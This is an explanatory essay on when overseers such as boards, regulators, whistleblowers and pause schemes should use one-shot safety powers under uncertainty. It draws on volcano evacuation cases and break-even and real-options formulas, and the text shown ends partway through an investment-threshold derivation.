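# Timing the use of one-shot safety interventions under uncertainty

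## What makes a safety power usable only once

A one-shot power lets its holder act against a danger, but in practice only once. The holder, called the overseer, may be a board, a regulator, a government or an insider. Sometimes the law sets the limit. More often, the first use removes what the power depended on, such as public support, surprise or the overseer's own position. Examples include a board whose members lose their seats after dismissing a chief executive, and an employee who gives a company's secrets to a newspaper.

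An overseer rarely knows how great the danger is. Early evidence tends to be weak, and acting on it may waste the power on a danger that does not exist. Waiting usually brings better evidence, but the disaster may come first, or the power may stop working. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this problem in the affairs of states in *The rational timing of surprise* (Axelrod, 1979). A state can surprise an enemy by using a double agent, a cracked code or a new weapon, but doing so usually risks revealing it. The state has to decide whether to take that risk now or keep the resource for something more important.

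### Four powers and what they cost

In most companies, the board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive, so whoever chooses the directors has indirect power over that decision. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove the directors of the commercial company under its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Dismissing a chief executive uses up the goodwill of staff and investors. The directors can also lose their seats, as most of those who dismissed OpenAI's Sam Altman in November 2023 did.

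A deployment halt stops the release of an AI model or withdraws one already released. At OpenAI, the chief executive normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but a safety committee of the foundation can order a halt even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Governments can also order halts. A halt can lose the company revenue and customers, and the overseer who ordered it loses credibility if the reasons turn out to be weak.

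Any employee who knows something the public does not can make a whistleblower disclosure, but those who do often lose their jobs, and sometimes more. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put at risk nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Legal protection is patchy because ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worry AI researchers break no law. California has since passed an AI law with its own whistleblower protections, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify.

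The last of the four, a pause trigger, is a condition, set in advance, under which one or more developers stop work on advanced AI. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities stops training and deploying it, and other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. The developers could hold this power themselves, voluntarily or by agreement, or leave it to an auditor who tests all their models. The state could also impose it by law. A pause takes time, weakens the developers' commercial position, and uses up some of the political support for stopping at all.

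### Irreversible, single-use and perishable

The phrase "one-shot" covers three properties that don't always occur together. A use of a power is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects. A power is single-use if its holder can use it only once, and perishable if the holder can lose it before using it. Scissors make irreversible cuts but are not single-use. A gift voucher with an expiry date is single-use and perishable, but using it is reversible if the shop accepts returns.

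Two of these properties have a convenient measure. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, took the point of view of a hacker who knows of a flaw in a target's computers and must choose when to exploit it. They described the hacker's resource with two probabilities:

- Stealth, S: the chance that the resource still works in the next period if its owner uses it now.
- Persistence, P: the chance that it still works in the next period if its owner leaves it alone.

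The same two numbers apply to safety powers. A power is single-use when S is close to 0 and perishable when P is well below 1. Both properties come in degrees, so a power that survives about half of its uses is half single-use. Neither number measures reversibility, which concerns the effects of using the power on the world rather than on the power itself.

S and P can differ widely. Over three years, outsiders independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the hundreds of flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, so an exploit built on one of them would have had a Persistence near 1, even if using it would have exposed it quickly. The designers of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, took great care to hide its work, but it relied on four unknown flaws, and Axelrod and Iliev judge that its Persistence was probably low. If a resource needs four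 flaws to stay open, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of lasting the year, the chance that all four last is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. A board's power to dismiss a chief executive similarly depends on a majority of votes, reliable information and a staff that will stay, and the board could lose any of these while it deliberates.

| Power | Irreversible? | Single-use? | Perishable? |
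|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a chief executive | Partly: a board can rehire, but cannot restore trust | Not in law, often in practice | Yes: others may replace the directors first |
| Deployment halt | Mostly not: service can resume | Not in law; in practice it depends on how the halt went | Yes: copies may spread beyond reach |
| Whistleblower disclosure | Yes | Nearly always, for one insider and one secret | Yes: the insider may lose access, or the secret may go stale |
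| Pause trigger | Work can resume, but lost time stays lost | Not by design; in practice uncertain | Yes: developers may leave the scheme, or outsiders may catch up |

Disclosure comes closest to having all three properties in full. Readers cannot unlearn a published secret, and a company that has identified the source will not give that person new ones. How far this holds depends on the channel. Alaga and Schuett suggest that employees could report a developer that skips its safety tests to an ethics board, an internal audit team or a regulator. Such a report stays confidential for a while, and the employee may keep their job and be able to report again, but this is not guaranteed. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, though the company denies any connection.

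The halt is the easiest of the four to undo. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that a US government order had led the company to withdraw two models on 12 June 2026. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted its controls on one of them 18 days later. But the power to halt a model can still be lost. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone may be running a copy, and an order to the company won't stop those copies. Alaga and Schuett conclude that developers who join their scheme should not publish the weights of their most advanced models.

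Whether the power to remove a chief executive can be used again depends mostly on what happens to the people who use it. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, compare OpenAI and Anthropic with the one earlier company where self-appointed guardians of a mission could overrule investors. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors with that right, and for two decades their disagreements stayed private. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the firm's Israeli licensee. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) recounts that Unilever overrode them the next year, gave the licensee a permanent right to sell in Israel, and later spun off its ice cream businesses. That permanent right was the only irreversible effect of the directors'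 decision, and it was the opposite of what they wanted. Their power had lasted about twenty years unused but did not survive its first serious use. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, P (the chance of surviving while unused) was close to 1 and S (the chance of surviving use) was close to 0.

Fried reads the 2023 OpenAI dismissal the same way, as an attempt to increase safety that reduced it. Two cases are weak evidence, and the second fits poorly because an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. We can't tell from either case whether a board with clear proof of danger would have kept its position.

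On paper, a pause trigger is the most reusable of the four. Alaga and Schuett want developers to stop "whenever, and each time" a model fails, and to resume once they have analysed the problem and met a safety threshold. People who favour pausing disagree about whether a second pause would get as much political support as the first. Some think an early pause would use up a limited stock of goodwill. Others expect the first pause to create the institutions and procedures needed for the next.

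### Limits set by law and limits set by circumstance

Some powers are single-use because the law attaches them to a single event. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the California Attorney General could object to the transaction, but he could not stop it once it had closed. He agreed not to object, provided that the information OpenAI had supplied was accurate and complete. In return he obtained, among other things, a right to at least 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material cut in its own rights. This right is weaker than the power to object to the restructuring, but he can use it repeatedly.

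The investors' power over Anthropic's trust is single-use by law in a different way, because a large enough majority of them can terminate the trust, and this can happen only once. So the trustees could lose their own power before they use it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the investors' power as a failsafe that lets stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, though the majority required grows over time. Anthropic has since gone public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, while Stokel-Walker stresses how many parties must agree before anyone can alter the structure. It is therefore hard to judge from outside how exposed the trustees are. Fried thinks the threat alone will make the trustees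 back off from a plan that investors strongly dislike.

An overseer can also give its power away. OpenAI's foundation controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, and the foundation's board decides whether to give them up. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, still listed the foundation's powers over directors and safety decisions as in force.

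Circumstances can limit a power to one use even when no document does. No law restricted OpenAI's board to one dismissal in 2023, but nearly all of the company's about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and that ended the dispute. An overseer can read a legal limit in a charter or contract, but it can be certain how much support a power has only by using it, and by then the support may be gone. Fried concedes that nobody has yet tested Anthropic's arrangement under pressure. Outsiders know even less, because companies have to publish very little about how they govern themselves, as the tax lawyer Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker.

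### A small example

In a hypothetical case, a regulator is allowed to suspend an AI model only once. The regulator does not know whether the model has a flaw that would let criminals use it to attack an electricity grid. Any danger will end in twelve months, when the grid operator finishes replacing its weak equipment.

Hazard is the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the flaw is real and the hazard of an attack is 2 percent a month. The chance of an attack within a year is then 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5 percent.

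The window is the period when using the power would still work. Here it is shorter than the year, because after nine months a foreign company gains the right to run its own copies of the model, and the regulator has no authority over those copies.

A miss is a failure to use the power before a real danger strikes. An attack in month five, with no suspension in force, is a miss. An attack in month eleven is also a miss, even though the regulator had no suspension left to use by then. If the flaw is real and the regulator never acts, the probability of an attack in months ten to twelve is 0.98⁹ − 0.98¹², or about 5 percent.

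A false alarm is a use of the power when the danger was not real or would not have struck. This includes suspending a sound model, or a flawed one that no criminal would have exploited in time. At this hazard, most suspensions of flawed models would be false alarms, because even with a real flaw, about 78 years in 100 would pass without an attack. The regulator may never find out whether a suspension was a false alarm, because if the suspension works, no attack happens whether or not one was coming.

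A stopping rule specifies, for every possible history of evidence, whether to act or wait. The regulator might decide to suspend the model as soon as two laboratories have reported the flaw, or at the end of month nine if only one has, and otherwise to wait. In the simpler rule Axelrod and Iliev use to illustrate their model, a die roll sets the stakes each year, and the owner uses the resource only on a 5 or a 6.

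A trigger is a condition, such as "two laboratories have reported the flaw", that is written down in advance and meant to set off the use of a power. It covers less than a stopping rule, since it gives the regulator no guidance for month nine if only one report has arrived. Somebody also has to decide whether the condition holds. Alaga and Schuett leave open what should count as failing their tests, which they call one of the hardest parts of the scheme. A pause is so intrusive that the threshold should be very high, but too high a threshold would let dangerous models through.

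## How likely must a disaster be before acting is worth it?

In the simplest version of the problem, the overseer has to decide now whether to use a power and cannot wait for more evidence. Acting costs C whether or not the danger is real. If the overseer does nothing, a disaster happens with probability p and causes a loss L. If acting would prevent the whole loss, the overseer is comparing a certain cost of C with an expected loss of pL. The two are equal at

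p* = C/L

The break-even probability, p*, is the probability of disaster at which acting and not acting have the same expected cost. If acting costs $1 million and the disaster would cost $50 million, p* is 2 percent, and the overseer should act at any higher probability.

Most actions prevent only part of the loss. If acting averts a share e of it, an overseer who acts pays C and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − e)L. Setting C + p(1 − e)L equal to pL gives

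p* = C/(eL)

The threshold p* is therefore twice as high for an action that averts half the loss as for an equally costly one that averts all of it. If C is greater than eL, p* is above 1 and the action isn't worth taking even if disaster is certain.

Suppose the regulator with a single suspension has to decide today. If the AI model's flaw is real, the chance of an attack within the year is 21.5 percent, but a suspension helps only during the nine-month window. The chance of an attack in that window is 1 − 0.98⁹, or 16.6 percent, so e is 16.6/21.5, or about 0.77. If a suspension costs $40 million and an attack would cost $2 billion, p* is 40/(0.77 × 2,000), or about 2.6 percent. An attack requires a real flaw, so the regulator should suspend the model if the chance that the flaw is real exceeds 2.6/21.5, or about 12 percent.

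If a power can be used only once, C also includes its holding value, the expected value of still having it later, including for a different danger. If the regulator puts this at $20 million, C rises to $60 million, and the flaw must be at least 18 percent likely for acting to be worth it.

### Evacuating a volcano

Volcanologists have worked out these quantities in unusual detail, because an evacuation is expensive and an eruption may kill thousands. Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, expressed the threshold in terms of the share of evacuees who would owe their lives to the order. Call this share E, the cost per evacuee R, and the amount society will pay to save a life V. Evacuating N people costs NR and saves lives worth NEV if the volcano erupts, so

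p* = R/(EV)

N cancels out. A city needs no stronger evidence than a village if the cost per person is the same.

Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, applied the formula to Vesuvius, near Naples. They based V on the Italian authorities' existing relocation scheme, which offered each family €30,000, or about €8,600 a person, to leave the most dangerous zone. A long-term resident's chance of dying in an eruption was about 1 percent, which implies about €860,000 per life saved. They rounded this down to €800,000. Three months away from home would cost about €8,000 a person, so R/V is 0.01. They set E at about 0.1, because the deadly flows of hot gas and ash would reach only 10 to 20 percent of the area and some residents would fail to leave in time. The break-even probability is 0.01/0.1, or 10 percent.

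Few scientists would announce an eruption they thought only 10 percent likely. Marzocchi and Woo point out that a volcanologist who waits for near certainty avoids blame for a false alarm, while the people living on the slopes bear the risk.

The threshold also depends on which event p describes. At Campi Flegrei, a volcanic field west of Naples where an eruption could start in many places, Marzocchi and Woo divided the map into small squares and estimated the chance that a deadly flow would hit each one. Nearly everyone in a square that is hit would die, so E is about 1 and the threshold falls to 1 percent. An official who compared the chance of an eruption anywhere in the field with that 1 percent would evacuate far too many people.

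Some evacuations are not worthwhile however strong the warning. Only about one Vesuvius eruption in ten would be large enough to threaten the outer zone, so even if an eruption were certain, the chance of danger there would be about 10 percent. Evacuating the zone would then be worthwhile only if more than a tenth of the residents would owe their lives to it, which Marzocchi and Woo thought unlikely.

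### Four thresholds for Auckland

Auckland, a city of 1.6 million people, sits on a volcanic field, and the next eruption could occur almost anywhere in it. In *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, Wild, Bebbington and colleagues (2023) calculated R from lost output of NZ$72,000 a person per year, plus NZ$100 a day in support for the 65 percent of evacuees who could not stay with friends or relatives. R came to NZ$7,977 per person for a one-month evacuation and NZ$23,931 for three months. For V they used either NZ$4.46 million, the transport ministry's figure, or NZ$1.8 million, 25 times annual output per person. They set E at 0.65 because 35 percent of surveyed residents said they would leave before any official order.

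| Value put on a life | One-month evacuation | Three-month evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| NZ$4.46 million | 0.28% | 0.83% |
| NZ$1.8 million | 0.68% | 2.05% |

The highest threshold is more than seven times the lowest, although all four cells describe the same volcano. Tripling the length of the evacuation triples the threshold, and switching between two official-looking values of a life changes it by a factor of 2.5.

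Wild and colleagues then applied the thresholds to an invented crisis, a 15-day sequence of 901 earthquakes leading to an eruption, and mapped which places to evacuate each day. As expected, the lowest threshold gave the largest zone. The zones also depended on how p was estimated. With the standard setting of their forecasting model, three of the four thresholds produced zones that spread away from the earthquakes as the eruption approached, although better information about the eruption's location should have shrunk them. They note that R leaves out distress and damage to the wider economy, and they do not consider the method ready for use in a real crisis.

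### Guadeloupe, 1976

La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, normally produced about 15 small earthquakes a month. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) gives a dated account of the rise in earthquakes and the official response. In November 1975, as a second swarm of earthquakes began, the head of the local observatory warned the prefect, the French state's representative on the island, that an eruption might come. The prefect asked for an emergency plan and issued it the following March, when the monthly count passed 600. In May the French president visited and asked for a policy of zero risk.

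On 8 July 1976 the volcano exploded without warning, and 25,000 people fled without an evacuation order. Scientists at the observatory thought steam had caused the explosion and saw no immediate danger. The prefect asked people to resume normal life, and nearly all had returned by 22 July. Haroun Tazieff, who ran the Paris geophysics institute's volcano observatories, announced a "total absence of risk", according to Beauducel (2008), and left for Ecuador.

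The earthquakes continued to increase. On 10 August John Tomblin, a volcanologist from Trinidad, estimated a 25 percent chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50 percent chance of a large eruption, or 12.5 percent overall. Two days later scientists reported that the ash contained fresh glass, a sign of new magma near the surface. On 15 August Tomblin and two colleagues told officials that the process was irreversible, and the prefect ordered everyone out of the danger zone. About 73,600 people left within a day, with no injuries, and some 2,000 refused to go. The next day the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

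No major eruption came. The volcano produced 26 steam explosions by March 1977 and killed nobody. In September American scientists found no fresh glass in the July ash, and researchers later traced the reported glass to deposits from an eruption in 1530. The prefect reopened the area in stages, and the evacuation, which cost about $342 million, ended in December. According to Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015) in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, the evacuation also helped to ruin the economy of the evacuated capital, Basse-Terre, and some islanders still think it was unnecessary.

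The break-even formula can roughly test whether the evacuation order was worth it. The evacuation cost about $4,650 per evacuee. With Tomblin's 12.5 percent and the Vesuvius value of 0.1 for E, it was worth it if society valued a life at more than 4,650/(0.125 × 0.1), or about $370,000 in 1976 money. The islanders had reason to expect a higher E, because in 1902 an eruption on nearby Martinique had killed almost the whole town of Saint-Pierre. If E was 0.5, a value of about $74,000 was enough. This test relies on hindsight about costs, because the prefect could not know in August how long the evacuation would last.

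Hincks and colleagues asked seven volcanologists to estimate how strongly each sign available in 1976 pointed to an eruption. Their combined answers gave a probability of about 0.4 for a magmatic eruption within three months of 31 August, and 0.5 for no eruption at all. Hincks and colleagues concluded that the decision to evacuate was "rational and defensible". The volcanologists already knew how the crisis had ended, and Hincks and colleagues admit that nobody could think exactly as they would have in 1976. But knowing that nothing happened would more likely have lowered the estimates than raised them.

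The prefect's decision was better than his reasoning. His figure of 1 in 10,000 was far from anything the scientists had told him. The president's demand for zero risk implied a break-even probability of zero, which would justify an evacuation after any tremor. Keeping people away after September was a separate decision from ordering them out in August, and the evidence for it was weaker.

### Nevado del Ruiz, 1985

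Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano in Colombia, became restless in November 1984. Geologists knew that its eruptions tended to melt ice and send mudflows down the valleys, but according to the US National Research Council's *Posteruption Hazard Watch and Disaster Planning* (1991), the mountain had no seismographs until scientists installed four portable ones in July 1985. On 11 September a steam explosion sent a mudflow down one valley. On 7 October the national geological institute produced a preliminary hazard map, and scientists recognised that several towns lay in the path of mudflows, but they could not say when an eruption would come.

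The government was slow to respond. It worked harder after September but was unwilling to risk the economic and political damage of an early evacuation or a false alarm. Local authorities had little advice or preparation. Officials planned to review the emergency plan for the town of Armero on 15 November. On the afternoon of the 13th, ash began to fall on the town. The main eruption started shortly after nine that evening and melted about a tenth of the ice cap, and the mudflows reached Armero about two and a half hours later. About 23,000 people died, most of them in Armero.

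No single official decided against evacuating. The government created a committee with sole power to order an evacuation around Ruiz only after the disaster. Until then, each authority could leave another to bear the consequences of a false alarm.

About three-quarters of Armero's inhabitants died, so E was roughly 0.75. With the Vesuvius ratio of 0.01 for R/V, the threshold for a three-month evacuation would have been about 1.3 percent. One night on higher ground would have cost about a ninetieth as much, which gives a threshold of about 0.015 percent. Ash was falling that evening, after a year of volcanic unrest and a mudflow in September, so a probability estimate below 0.015 percent would have been hard to defend.

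An evacuation order does not guarantee that people leave. When Ruiz erupted again on 4 January 1986, the new committee ordered an evacuation, but the National Research Council reports that few people left. It also reports that the warning took three hours to reach the public, although mudflows could have hit some towns within 45 minutes. The eruption was too small to threaten anyone. If only one resident in ten leaves in time, e is 0.1 and the break-even probability is ten times as high as if everyone did.

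### Good decisions with bad outcomes

An overseer who always acts at exactly the right threshold will still raise many false alarms. If the break-even probability is 2 percent, 98 in 100 uses at that threshold will prove unnecessary. The regulator who suspends a model with a 12 percent chance of a real flaw prevents an attack in about 2 cases out of 100. So we can learn very little about the prefect's decision from the fact that nothing happened in Guadeloupe, since no eruption was the most likely outcome even under Hincks and colleagues' higher estimate.

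Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, show that a policy can be worthwhile even if it produces many false alarms. They ran a forecasting model on old earthquake records and calculated what closing a volcano at every warning would have cost. At Whakaari, a New Zealand island where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, they assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a loss of $20 million, so a miss costs $4 million on average, eight times as much as a false alarm. Acting on the warnings there would have cut total losses by more than 30 percent. At Ontake in Japan, where 63 people died in 2014, the model would have raised 40 false alarms and still cut losses by about 90 percent, because a false alarm there only closes some footpaths. The Ontake figure rests on a single eruption, and both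 estimates assume that visitors keep obeying the closures.

Misses can be reasonable too. If the chance of disaster is 1 percent and the threshold for acting is 2 percent, doing nothing is the right decision, even though a disaster will follow one time in a hundred. Ontake gave little or no recognisable warning in 2014, and the officials who left its paths open did not have the model that Ardid and colleagues tested more than a decade later. The officials' inaction at Ruiz is harder to excuse because of the hazard map, the falling ash and the small burden of spending a night on higher ground. It would have been just as poor a decision if the mudflows had stopped short of the town.

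The press tends to judge evacuations by their results. Twenty years after the Guadeloupe evacuation, the Los Angeles Times' *Volcanoes* noted that the big eruption had still not come, and asked whether the neighbouring island of Montserrat was about to repeat the experience. The following year, an eruption on Montserrat killed 19 people inside the evacuated zone and destroyed the capital.

### Why famous cases mislead

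Suppose 1,000 officials each face a 1 percent chance of disaster, and acting is worthwhile only if the chance is above 2 percent. All of them rightly do nothing, and about ten disasters follow. Inquiries into those disasters find ignored warning signs in each and recommend acting sooner. Nobody studies the roughly 990 other cases, which had the same signs but no disaster. A reader of the inquiries would conclude that such signs are almost always followed by disaster, when this happened in only about 1 percent of cases.

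A second bias works in the opposite direction, because a prevented disaster often leaves nothing to see. Volcano evacuations are a partial exception, since the eruption still happens. After Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, anyone could see what the evacuation had prevented. But a suspension that stops an attack looks the same as a false alarm. A history of such powers would therefore contain conspicuous misses, apparent false alarms and very few recognised successes, so overseers would seem to have either waited too long or acted unnecessarily.

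A period without casualties can also make a hazard seem smaller than it is. Ruapehu, a New Zealand volcano with ski fields on its slopes, had two minor eruptions during the years Ardid and colleagues studied. Neither hurt anyone, which they attribute to lucky timing, since up to 10,000 people a day visit in the ski season. The geological record is incomplete too. Hincks and colleagues warn that small eruptions of La Soufrière before Europeans settled the island left few traces, so a simple count wrongly suggests that they have become more common.

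### When nobody can estimate the odds

The main objection to using p* for new dangers is that nobody knows p or L. Volcanologists have thousands of years of deposits to count, while an overseer worried about an unprecedented AI disaster has no earlier cases. Even volcanologists' estimates can be extremely uncertain. When Hincks and colleagues asked experts how often magma disturbs La Soufrière, the pooled range was from once in about 3,300 years to three times a year. Putting numbers on p and L can make a guess look more precise than it is, and an overseer can choose the numbers to support a decision already made.

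One reply is that the overseer only needs to know which side of the threshold p falls on. If p* is 2 percent and every serious estimate lies between 5 and 40 percent, the disagreement doesn't change the decision. Ardid and colleagues varied the costs of false alarms and misses over several orders of magnitude and found that warning levels in the middle of their range reduced losses under most assumptions. They advise agencies to start with such a level and adjust it as results come in. This helps with uncertainty about C and L, but they could count misses using records of past eruptions, and an overseer facing a new danger has no such records.

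Overseers also can't avoid estimating p by refusing to give a number. An overseer who does nothing when C/L is 1 percent is behaving as if p were below 1 percent, and others can ask why. Writing the numbers down at least shows where people disagree. In Guadeloupe, officials learned more from Tomblin's two probabilities than from Tazieff's assurance that there was no risk, because others could dispute each probability separately.

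If C stayed fixed as L grew, this reply would be weak for the largest disasters. For human extinction, C/L would be almost zero, and any rumour would justify using the power. But the value of holding a one-shot power grows with L. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the power, if kept, would later prevent a different disaster of the same size. C is then at least 0.05L, so p* cannot fall below 5 percent however large L is. The overseer also has to estimate the chance of later dangers, which is no easier.

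If an overseer must decide today, the expected loss from doing nothing depends only on the average value of p, so uncertainty about p does not by itself favour either acting or doing nothing. Suppose the overseer thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent. The average is 5.05 percent, so with a threshold of 2 percent the overseer should act, even though there is an even chance that the danger is far too small to justify it. If the decision can wait and next month's evidence would reveal which figure is right, keeping the decision open has a value that the break-even formula leaves out.

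## When waiting for more information pays

Option value is what an overseer gains by keeping a decision open while more information arrives. Real options theory, which is used to measure it, is based on ideas from finance. A financial option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price, so the holder can watch the share price before deciding. A firm that could build a factory, or a board that could dismiss a chief executive, can often wait for more information in the same way.

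Suppose that using a power loses 10 units of value but prevents a loss of 100 if the danger is real, which has probability 0.2. That is above the break-even probability of 10/100, or 0.1, so an overseer who has to decide today should act. On average, acting is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 more than never acting.

Now suppose the overseer can wait until the truth comes out. If the danger turns out not to be real, the overseer does nothing and saves the cost. If it is real, the overseer uses the power and gains 100 − 10 = 90, unless the danger has already struck. If h is the chance that a real danger strikes during the wait, waiting is worth

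0.2 × (1 − h) × 90 = 18(1 − h)

This is more than 10 if h is below 0.44. At h = 0.1 waiting is worth 16.2, so the option value is 6.2.

An overseer who can wait should therefore require a higher probability of danger before acting. With cost C and loss L, acting at once is better only if the probability is above

C/(C + h(L − C))

At h = 0.1, this is 10/19, or about 53 percent, which is more than five times the break-even probability. At h = 1, a real danger always strikes before the overseer can learn of it, and the formula reduces to C/L.

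These figures are for a wait that reveals whether the danger is real. If the overseer learns nothing, waiting is worth 10 − 18h, which is never better than acting now. Partial information falls in between. Suppose a test flags 80 percent of real dangers and 20 percent of imaginary ones. Waiting for the test is then better than acting now only if h is below about 0.19. If the test flags 60 percent of real dangers and 40 percent of imaginary ones, the danger is still 14 percent likely after a clear result. That is above the break-even probability, so the overseer would act whatever the result and gains nothing from the test.

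### Wild land and bad news

Arrow and Fisher (1974) brought the idea into environmental economics in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A society that preserves wild land can still develop it later, when it knows more about what the land is worth, but it cannot undo development. Preservation therefore has an extra value that a comparison of expected costs and benefits misses, which economists call quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. According to the OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

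Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980; journal version 1983) used the same reasoning to explain why firms stop investing in uncertain times. Under his rule, a firm should commit only if delay costs more than the expected loss from committing today, which is the chance that next period's information will reveal the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake.

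In the example, acting now is a mistake with probability 0.8, and the overseer then loses 10, so the expected loss from acting mistakenly is 8. The expected loss from delay is 18h, because with probability 0.2h a real danger strikes and the overseer misses a gain of 90. The two expected losses are equal when h is 0.44, as before. An investigation that revealed the truth immediately would be worth 8 to the overseer.

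Waiting is valuable only because it may bring bad news that would make acting a mistake, which economists such as Maoz call the bad news principle. A firm that has already built its factory would have gained nothing by waiting to hear that demand had risen. For an overseer, the "bad" news is that the danger is not real, because using the power would then be a waste. The possibility of learning that the danger is even worse than it seemed is no reason to wait.

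Waiting is also worth more when the current estimate rests on little evidence. Bernanke describes an investor's beliefs as an urn of white and black marbles, in which the share of white marbles is the estimated probability and each new observation adds one marble. An overseer with one white marble among five and another with 20 among 100 both estimate the danger at 20 percent. Five black marbles in a row would lower the first estimate to the break-even 10 percent, but lowering the second that far would take a hundred. The second overseer therefore has little reason to wait for more evidence of the same kind.

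### Waiting to learn and waiting to save

Besides waiting to learn whether the danger is real, the overseer may wait to save the single-use power for a worse one. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a different danger will appear later and cause a loss of 300, and that using the power would avert it but again cause a loss of 10. Saving the power for that danger is worth 0.1 × 290 = 29. Using it on the first danger gains only 10, so the overseer should save it even if no more evidence about the first danger will arrive.

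If the power can be reused, there is no need to save it. The table shows the value of acting now and the value of waiting in each case.

| Power | Chance that a real danger strikes during the wait | Act now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use | 10% | 10 | 40 |
| Reusable | 10% | 39 | 45.2 |
| Single-use | 50% | 10 | 35.1 |
| Reusable | 50% | 39 | 38 |

At 50 percent, the holder of a reusable power should act at once because waiting to learn is too dangerous, but the holder of a single-use power should still wait, given the same evidence. For a single-use power, the value of learning and the value of saving the power for later can't simply be added, because an overseer who uses it on the first danger no longer has it for the second.

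An overseer may say that it needs more evidence when it is saving its one-shot power for later. These two reasons for delay have different remedies. Faster investigation shortens a wait for information, but it does little for an overseer that is afraid of being left without a power. That overseer would be more willing to act if someone made the power reusable or provided another one.

Both reasons fit a general rule that Bernanke takes from the theory of finance, which is to act when the expected net gain from acting now exceeds the holding value. In the first row of the table, the gain is 10 and the holding value is 40, so the overseer should wait. If a power sometimes survives use, acting risks only part of the holding value. If the overseer expects to learn nothing more about the first danger, and an unused power always lasts, it should act when the power has more than about a 66 percent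 chance of surviving use, because the expected loss of holding value is then below 10.

An overseer who can always imagine a worse danger might never use its power, and the rule allows this if the imagined danger is likely enough. But the holding value falls as the remaining opportunities to use the power run out. In Bernanke's model, the holding value is zero in the last period in which the investor can commit, so an investor who reaches that period should go ahead with any project worth more than it costs. An overseer who still finds reasons to save its power near the end of its term, or of the danger, is probably overestimating what the power will be worth later.

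### How far benefits should exceed costs

Investment theory gives a more exact answer for decisions that a firm can postpone indefinitely. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) starts with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth $300 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the firm should wait. If it had to build now or never, it should build now.

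Real prices do not settle down after a year. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, published as an article in 1986, solved the case in which the value of a project keeps moving at random. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* made the approach widely known. The firm should invest once the project's value, V, reaches a threshold, V*, given by

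V*/I = b/(b − 1)

where

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- V is what the project would be worth if the firm invested now, and I is the cost, which the firm cannot recover.
- r is the interest rate on a safe asset.
- δ is the payout rate, the income that the firm gives up each year by waiting, as a share of V.
- σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in V.
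- b describes how steeply the worth of the option rises with V.

The option to invest is worth aVᵇ, where a is a constant. The first equation follows from two conditions at the threshold V*. The option's value must equal what the firm gets by investing, V* − I. Its slope must equal the slope of V − I, which is 1, or the firm could do better by investing a little earlier or later. Together these conditions give V*/b = V* − I, so V* = bI/(b − 1).

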